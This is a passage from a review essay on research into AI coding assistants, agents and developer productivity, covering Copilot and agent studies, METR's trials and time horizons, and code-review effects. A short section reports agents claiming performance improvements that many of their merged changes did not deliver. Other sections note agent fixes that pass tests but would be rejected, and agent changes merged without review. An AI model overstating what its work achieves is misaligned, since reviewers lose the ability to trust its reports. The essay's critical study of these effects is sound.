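An assistant might also let people do work they could not otherwise do, which matters to an employer who can't find enough specialists. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Within each school, they randomly assigned apprentices to use either a ChatGPT Pro account or a computer without internet access. Each apprentice then did one task from the apprenticeship curriculum and two that went beyond it, into work normally done by early-career software or network engineers.

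Apprentices with AI scored roughly twice as high as those without it, a gain of 26 to 44 percentage points. On the two tasks beyond their training, the gain was 26 to 31 points. Part of it came from apprentices attempting a task they would otherwise have left blank, but AI also raised the scores of those who handed something in. The gain was largest on the task within the curriculum, which suggests that AI helped most where apprentices had some knowledge to combine with it.

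After each task the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse on any task and better on several. The questions tested understanding minutes after the work, not what an apprentice could do alone six months later. Maier and colleagues, who also pooled studies of programming students, found that AI clearly raised exam scores when students could use it in the exam, but that the effect was close to zero (−0.06) when they could not. Brosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which software engineers who delegated coding tasks entirely to AI worked more productively but learned less.

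These gains are also hard to translate into productivity at work. The researchers gave the control group no internet access, to match the apprentices' official exams. Real IT staff have the internet, as Peng and colleagues' control group did, so the comparison probably exaggerates what AI adds in an ordinary office. Higher marks also may not mean more usable output, since a network design that earns 60% of the marks may still not work.

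Apprentices who rated themselves as better at using AI tended to gain more, while their earlier schooling made no systematic difference. This gives employers a reason to test whether training in the tool increases the gain.

### Coding agents at Microsoft

Unlike the version of Copilot in those trials, a coding agent carries out a whole task with little supervision, reading files, writing and running code, and trying again if the code fails. Controlled evidence on agents is scarce. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the economic research and finds only studies of code completion or chat. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me*, ran an early controlled study with developers who regularly used an assistant. An agent reduced the effort tasks required and completed some that the developers might not have managed, but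 they did not always understand what it had done.

New trials have also become harder to run because more developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI.

Companies have therefore turned to their own records. The word "trial" in a company report may mean only that some staff tried the tool before the rest. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a trial at the software company Zoominfo, which tested Copilot with 126 engineers before extending it to more than 400. Satisfaction was 72%, and the median time reduction was 20%.

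The most detailed company study of agents comes from Microsoft. In early 2026 its engineers could use Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that programmers run by typing instructions in a text window called the command line. Access was not randomised, so Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated what the early users would have done without the agents. They compared merged pull requests by engineers who used either tool in the second week of January with those by engineers who never used them. They used fifteen months of earlier data on how the two groups' output usually moved together to predict the users' output for the next 115 days. The users merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

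As a check, the researchers applied the same method as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, before these engineers used them. The estimated effect was −1.1%, close to the expected zero. This supports the prediction, but it can't rule out that something else changed when the engineers adopted the agents. For example, they may have tried an agent in January because they were starting a project with a lot of code to write, in which case they would have merged more pull requests anyway.

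Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days, than in their own weeks without one. They treat this result as an association. Using an agent more may lead engineers to merge more pull requests, but busy weeks may also lead them to use it more.

The 24% gain from agents is close to the 26% from the Copilot experiments, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft's engineers had already used Copilot in their editors for several years, so the 24% came on top of any gain from Copilot. It also covers only engineers who were already merging at least two pull requests in four weeks.

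The estimated gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. The researchers saw no sign that the gain was fading, since the intervals overlap, but the data are also consistent with a moderate decline.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. This matters most for their comparison of GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Code, in which they found a gain of 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. They suggest that engineers used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's systems better. Because the tools weren't randomly assigned, the comparison can't show which is better.

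### Why the results differ so much

The task is part of the explanation, because assistants do best on work that resembles their training material, and web servers are common in public code. Cui and colleagues suspect that Accenture's developers, who serve clients in many industries, used less common languages, for which Copilot had fewer training examples. Faster typing also removes only a small part of the delay at Accenture, where a pull request changes a client's live software and has to pass several reviews. Before the experiment, Accenture's developers completed an average of 0.13 pull requests a week, compared with 0.86 at Microsoft.

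Experience also changes the result, and the direction seems to depend on the tool. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers, although the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot raised pull requests by 39% among more recent hires and by 13% among longer-serving developers, but chance could easily have produced this gap. They grouped developers by time at Microsoft, and a recent hire may have programmed for decades. Recent hires were also more likely to adopt Copilot, so when an employer simply offers it, the groups differ by more than the effect on users alone suggests.

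The advantage of newcomers is less clear with agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found the largest gains among the newest and the longest-serving engineers, with smaller gains in between, but they caution that engineers in their first year may simply have been settling in. In a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, reported by the trade publication LeadDev, senior developers used agents more effectively. A likely reason is that a completion tool supplies code that a beginner would otherwise look up, whereas using an agent requires dividing up the work and recognising bad results. Several engineers in Microsoft's internal survey made the same point about their junior colleagues.

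The same tool can appear to have different effects on the same people depending on which outcome researchers count. At Accenture, Copilot was estimated to raise pull requests by 18%, lower commits by 4% and raise builds, the attempts to turn code into a working program, by 92%. Only the rise in builds was statistically significant, and the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. The developers may have been accepting suggestions and running the program to see whether they worked, so the rise in builds would reflect trial and error more than output.

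Maier and colleagues preferred commits when a study reported several measures, so their average includes Cui and colleagues' weaker result for commits rather than the 26% gain in pull requests. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 productivity indicators across the research on coding assistants, with a typical study using about five.

A measure becomes even less reliable when managers make it a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Engineers can meet such a goal by splitting the same work into more pull requests. A company running its own trial should choose the outcome measure before anyone sees the results and avoid rewarding people for raising it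 during the trial.

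## Experienced developers, coding agents and the limits of trials

Most of the trials described so far gave developers an artificial exercise or counted their pull requests. In early 2025, METR instead timed experienced developers on real tasks. The developers described each task before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Lijo re-analysed this trial, and Imas summarises its finding that programmers felt faster but worked more slowly.

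### Real tasks in familiar code

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and their reviewers held new code to high standards.

Each developer listed bug reports, feature requests and other jobs that the project needed, in pieces of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then picked roughly half the tasks at random, and for those the developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. For the other tasks they could search the web but not use generative AI. In both cases they sent the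 finished code for review, made the changes the reviewer wanted and recorded the hours they had spent, including time after review.

Every developer worked both with and without the tool, so differences in skill between developers matter much less than in a trial that gives the tool to only some of them. This design made it possible to detect an effect with only 16 people.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is equivalent to about 16% less output per hour. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were, by chance, slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by using each developer's forecast of the time without AI as a measure of difficulty. Other ways of calculating the effect also gave a slowdown.

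The 19% is the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it. In the screen recordings that the researchers checked, developers did not use AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, although the researchers offered them money for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

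The 19% slowdown was calculated from times the developers recorded themselves, yet the same developers believed AI had sped them up. Recording how long a task took is fairly easy, but judging what AI contributed means estimating how long the task would have taken without it, which nobody observes. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They were wrong only about the difference AI made, including its direction.

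Domenic Denicola, one of the 16, maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. In an account on domenic.me, Denicola describes 19 tasks done on weekends in March and April 2025, nine with AI allowed and ten without. Denicola found repetitive jobs, such as writing dozens of similar tests, more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible was a kind of game, but did not think the work went faster. The agent did not match the style of neighbouring files, got stuck in loops over trivial formatting errors, and sometimes wrote three or four good tests in a row before going badly wrong. One model kept adding a constant that is not in the web standard.

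Two of Denicola's tasks with AI each took more than four hours, though one was forecast to take 30 minutes and the other an hour. Denicola cautions against drawing strong conclusions from them, since they might have taken even longer without AI, and the forecasts for tasks without AI were also sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

The screen recordings fit this account. Becker and colleagues had people label 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that were free of faults. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem quicker than it was.

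### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help. They already knew the code, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code. Much of what contributors needed to know about these old projects, such as why the code did something in an odd way, was not written down where the tools could use it.

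Four of these five concern how well the expert, project and tool fit together. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The researchers found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, most of them about flaws in the experiment. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24%, so an unfamiliar editor is not the cause. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. The models were not out of date, since developers mostly used the best available at the time.

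The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or missing. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This counts against inexperience, the explanation that critics of the trial might suggest first. Denicola, who had hardly used coding agents before, also doubts that inexperience mattered much. AI may also have led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, so some of the extra time may have gone into extra work. But the developers who reported doing this slowed down less than the rest, which weakens that explanation.

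The researchers caution that the trial is too small to test any one of these explanations properly. It may also be too small to predict much about the next trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates what repeat trials would find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The results range from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows people down on average. These figures depend heavily on the borrowed assumption about variation. Still, one trial with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero is weak evidence for a general rule that AI slows experts down.

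### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten came from the first trial, and the other 47 developers worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. The design was the same, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

| | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval | Change in output per hour |
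|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

A negative change in time means that developers finished sooner. METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' result as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial, which would be right only if −18% meant another slowdown. Denicola's account of the first trial describes a slowdown but prints the interval with minus signs.

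Other readers correctly reported that the follow-up estimated a speedup, but overstated how certain it was. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled all the developers and estimated that AI cut the time per task by 6%.

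### How missing tasks distort the estimate

METR calls the follow-up data "very weak evidence" for how much the effect had grown since early 2025, mainly because the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most.

Some developers would not join or stay in a trial that required them to do half their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse. If their expectations are even roughly right, their absence makes the estimated gain too small.

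Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Withholding such tasks can make a trial understate the time AI saves. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the others, it saves 250 minutes out of 1,000, or 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial covers only seven tasks and measures a saving of 100 minutes out of 700, or 14%.

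A third problem arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the most laborious ones, the measured average time without AI is too short and the estimated gain from AI is again too small.

The lower pay probably made these problems worse, though METR attributes them mostly to developers' higher expectations of AI. It also makes the trials harder to compare. The ten returning developers went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, but their pay and the tasks they were willing to submit changed along with the tools.

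Running several agents at once also makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for the 40 minutes it runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. Recording 55 minutes would make AI look slower than it was. Recording 15 minutes would be more accurate, but it would leave out the time lost switching between jobs and so make AI look faster than it was. METR could not tell which of these its developers had done. In the first trial, developers had mostly worked on one task at a time.

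Two more problems may bias the results for or against AI. Having agents led some developers to favour tasks that agents do well, so the time saved on those tasks may overstate the gain on the work they used to do. Some also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. That is reasonable, since refusals and withheld tasks, the two problems METR considers most serious, both hide gains. But this reasoning covers only bias, and the estimate could still be too high by chance. Developers in the first trial also greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

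TFD estimates how much the missing data could matter. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. If half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones observed, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD presents this figure as a rough exercise, not a best guess, and uses the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a large difference. The figure would be too low if many withheld tasks were like the one that falls from 20 hours to two.

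### Newer estimates

METR listed several ways to address these problems, including shorter experiments with higher pay and a return to tasks set by the researchers. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from withholding tasks, but some of them would have to give up AI altogether.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could withhold the tasks best suited to AI. However, the pilot covers only one task, and because it measures the gain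 from a better model, it can't show how either group would have compared with people working without AI.

Other estimates are based on how people already use AI. In one note, METR used records of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate that they finished their tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The note's author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. People give an agent the tasks that suit it, including some they would never have done by hand.

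Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. How much faster coding became cannot be inferred from the eightfold rise, because code is only one ingredient of research. By METR's calculation, if extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast. A much smaller speed-up would be enough if extra code is very valuable in itself.

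METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate is also for the progress of a whole laboratory, which depends on much more than how quickly each person works.

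### Rising capability on test tasks

Newer estimates tend to be higher partly because the tools have improved so much. METR tracks this improvement with a measure it calls the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each task takes. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works.

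Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally charted the time horizon as doubling every four months, and found in its update that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The gains have been strongest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A result from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what current tools can do.

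In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable time horizons beyond 16 hours, and its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did less well on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

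METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently too long or too short. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

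### From test tasks to a job

A long time horizon does not translate directly into productivity. METR's test tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the human times had little or no background in them, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. The 16 developers in the first trial had spent an average of five years on their projects and might have finished the same task far sooner. An agent that matches a competent newcomer can therefore still be of little help to the person who built the system.

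An agent's reliability also affects whether it saves time. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours by hand and an agent succeeds at it half the time. Instructing the agent takes 10 minutes and checking its work takes 20. If the check always catches a failure, and the developer then does the task by hand, the average time is 30 + 0.5 × 120 = 90 minutes, a saving of 25%. If checking takes an hour, the average is 70 + 60 = 130 minutes, 10 minutes longer than doing the task by hand. In general, delegation saves time only if instructing and checking take less time than the task's length multiplied by the agent's chance of success, which is 60 minutes here. A developer who can run other agents during the wait gains more, but still has to check each result.

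Agents' code needs checking because most employers expect more than code that passes tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has agents fix real problems in open-source software. In a study listed in METR's notes, maintainers of that software would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR found the same gap in the first trial's projects, where an agent could often write the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation.

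Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the research institute expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a different capability index, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of 30.

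AI also changes which tasks people do. METR distinguishes between the gain on the tasks people did before, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build, in half an hour, an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. AI makes that task 20 times as fast. But the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the chart, and if it is worth only an hour of other work, the gain in value is a factor of two.

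Between February and April 2026, METR therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much. METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of that gain. One is its own first trial, in which developers also had to guess what they would have achieved without AI.

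## From faster coding to finished software

The technical workers in METR's survey had to guess what their work was worth. A more reliable measure is the output of a whole team or project after its developers start using AI. Gains measured this way are often smaller than gains on a single task.

### Why faster coding can leave work waiting

To change a program, somebody specifies what it should do, a developer writes the code, a colleague reviews it, people or automated tools test it, and the team releases it to users. If AI speeds up only the coding, the slowest stage still limits how fast the team can release changes.

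Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 25. If AI raises the number written to 30, the team finishes only 25. Coding output has risen by 50% but finished output by only 25%, and the backlog grows by five requests a week. After ten weeks, 50 requests are waiting, which is two weeks' work for the reviewers. They can clear the backlog by spending less time coding, but that reduces the gain.

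Delays grow even before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where work arrives and is completed at random moments, the average time in review is 1/(capacity − arrivals). With capacity for 25 requests a week and 20 arriving, that is a fifth of a week, or one working day. With 24 arriving, it is a full week. A 20% increase in requests therefore makes the average review take five times as long. Real teams can move urgent work to the front, but the model shows how writing more code can make users wait longer.

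*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer directing four AI agents built a digital signature service at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco. The engineer delivered it in nine weeks, half the time the bank had planned for a team of four. Output per hour, measured in the bank's own complexity points, rose more than fivefold between the first three weeks and the last three. Yet the average time to deliver a piece of work stayed between 15 and 20 days, probably because work was waiting for acceptance tests, accessibility checks and other teams. The fivefold rise overstates the gain, since the first three weeks went largely on setting up, which earns few points. The study also has no comparison group, and several of the researchers work for the bank.

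Google's 2024 DORA report, a survey of tens of thousands of developers, found a similar mismatch on a larger scale. According to *Vibe Coding*, developers widely expected AI to make them more productive, but their organisations were delivering less software, and it was less stable.

### Output of whole projects

Developers rarely label code as AI-written, so Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a program to recognise it in public projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code. They collected functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written, mostly in 2018. One language model then described each function in English, and a second wrote a new version from the description. Given one human-written and one AI-written function, the trained program could tell which was the AI's about 96% of the time. Using this program, they estimated that AI was writing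 29% of new Python functions by US developers by the end of 2024.

The researchers then compared each of about 100,000 US developers with themselves at other times. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), put the figure at 2.4%. The true effect may be larger, because the program sometimes confuses human and AI code, which blurs the difference between heavy and light users. Correcting for these errors raised the estimate substantially. But developers may use AI more in quarters when they have a lot of code to write, which would make the estimate too high.

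In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant change in commits after developers at NAV IT, the technology division of Norway's welfare agency, adopted Copilot. They searched 703 repositories, which store projects' code and its history, but analysed only 39 developers, 25 who used Copilot and 14 who did not. Cui and colleagues needed thousands of developers to detect a 26% gain, so a sample of 39 cannot rule one out.

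The study is more useful as an example of selection bias. Copilot users made more than twice as many commits as their colleagues in the year after the tool arrived, but they had also done so the year before. A manager who looked only at the later year could have concluded that Copilot doubled output.

Developers may also like a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 developers with access to Copilot at the US bank BNY Mellon. About 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

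### Discussion, review and code quality

Copilot seems to have increased both code and discussion. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied GitHub projects in 2021 and 2022. They used projects without Copilot to estimate what would have happened in each Copilot project without the tool. Copilot raised code contributions by 5.9%, with 3.4% more people contributing and 2.1% more contributions per person. More than half of the gain therefore came from additional contributors, and only the 2.1% comes close to a gain in productivity.

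The time to merge a contribution rose by 8%. More people joined the discussion of each change, and each said more. The projects still merged more code on time overall, so the delay offset only part of the gain.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) examines how access to GitHub Copilot affects the way developers divide their work. GitHub gave free access to people who maintain the most popular open-source projects, using an internal ranking with a secret cut-off. Developers just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so the researchers compared the two groups, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Among developers eligible for free access, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of their recorded activity, while project management, which includes answering reported problems and reviewing other people's code, fell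 by 10 points. These are shares of actions on GitHub, not of hours, so they do not show how much time developers shifted between the two.

The effect is implausibly large. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only 6.1 percentage points. If the offer changed only those extra users' behaviour, the share of their work spent on project management must have fallen by about 160 points on average (10 ÷ 0.061), which is impossible because a share can't fall by more than 100. Chance, unrecorded use of Copilot or some other difference between the groups must explain part of the result. Two of the five researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, and GitHub helped fund the study.

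The direction of the shift is more plausible, but the shift is not entirely beneficial. Eligible developers reviewed fewer pull requests, and other people may have had to review them instead.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied code over a longer period in 806 open-source projects that had added a settings file for the code editor Cursor. They took the file's date as the start of use, which for most projects fell between August 2024 and March 2025. Using a difference-in-differences analysis, they compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that never added such a file. In the first month, Cursor projects made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines of code, but both gains had disappeared after two months.

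The effects on quality lasted. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. Among projects of similar size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but the code was still about 9% more complex.

He and colleagues argue that these problems slowed later work. In their model, though, complexity would have to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel out the boost from Cursor. The actual increases were far smaller, so they can explain only part of why the boost faded. A more likely reason is that many developers tried Cursor and gave it up, since output stayed higher in projects that kept updating their Cursor settings. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and a company that requires review and testing might have caught more of the poor code.

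### Whether novices or experts gain more

In the company trials of Copilot, less experienced developers tended to gain most, but in repository data the pattern is often reversed. Daniotti et al. found that senior developers made 6.2% more commits at the average level of AI use, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain. Song et al. also found larger gains among core developers, who control a project's code, than among occasional contributors.

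Differences in take-up do not explain this. The newest GitHub users gained less even though they had AI write 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced. The company trials estimated the gain per user, which already accounts for recent hires being more eager to adopt Copilot.

The choice of outcome may explain some of the difference. Cui and colleagues measured pull requests and Daniotti et al. measured commits, and AI could help a beginner finish a change without adding to the number of commits. Neither count includes reviewers' time. Song and colleagues found that the time needed to merge code rose more for occasional contributors than for core developers. A company trial that counts pull requests would record a junior developer's extra ones as a gain but omit the extra hours a senior colleague spends checking them.

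*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) attributes a productivity loss among experts to this kind of burden. It compared open-source projects in languages that GitHub endorsed for Copilot with projects in other languages. This comparison shows which developers could easily have used Copilot, not which ones did, and anything else that affected the two groups of languages differently would distort the result.

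Timing is a weak explanation, because the trials ran in 2022 and 2023 and the repository data cover those years and 2024. Newer tools don't clearly favour one group either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that gains up to April 2026 were similar at every level of seniority at the software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output.

The studies also use "novice" for different groups. Novices in the Microsoft trial were recent hires, while someone new to GitHub may be a student. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers are quicker to spot mistakes in AI-written code, which would matter more for people working without supervision. Since the gap in the Microsoft trial could also be due to chance, an employer has little reason to reserve these tools for juniors or seniors.

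### When agents write most of the code

A customer-support software company that set out to double its output is the best-documented case of a firm where AI writes most of the code. It gave its engineers commercial AI tools without usage limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

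Output per engineer nearly doubled only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The pull requests also became larger, so engineers did not meet the target by splitting up their work. Working on more days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in old ones, which fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, long-established projects.

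The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more of the code than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later undid and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat. This is reassuring, but these measures include only problems noticed within the period.

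The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The researchers also consider the company an unusually favourable case, so its result is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical firm should expect.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code from five coding agents with code written by people in popular public GitHub projects, those with more than 100 "stars" (the site's equivalent of a bookmark). Here, too, rework did not surge within 90 days of merging, but the agents differed widely. The odds that a project later undid a change were half the human level for the best agent and about 30% above it for the worst. Developers may have given agents small, well-defined tasks, in which case the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

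Many of these changes get little human attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's and more often without review, though the gap in review is narrowing. In projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes were merged without review, compared with 8% to 14% of people's changes, whatever the type. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million pull requests in which agents were sometimes linked to quicker decisions but not to better reviews.

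A merged change may not do what its description promises. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged changes that AI agents claimed would make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine produced no significant gain or made things worse. With only 30 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. Projects accepted such changes more readily when they had accepted the same agent's work before, so they may have relied on the agent's record instead of checking carefully. Even reviewed and merged pull requests are therefore an imperfect measure of finished work when estimating productivity.

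*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes removing the bottleneck by having agents check every change and requiring human approval only for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. That would shorten the wait, and the software company has already moved some way towards it. However, review also teaches colleagues how the code works. Supporters of the proposal say that agents can explain code better than a hurried senior engineer, but colleagues would still have to read those explanations to learn from them.

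Rapid growth in a project's output can also have causes other than AI. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, tracked vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The project went from 38 merged pull requests a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. Comments per request rose from 0.87 to 3.63, so total monthly comments rose from about 33 to about 2,900. But the number of contributors also grew by about ten every month, because language models were attracting more developers. Without a comparison group or a count of hours, we can learn almost nothing about productivity from the twentyfold rise in merged requests.

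### What AI companies report about their own engineers

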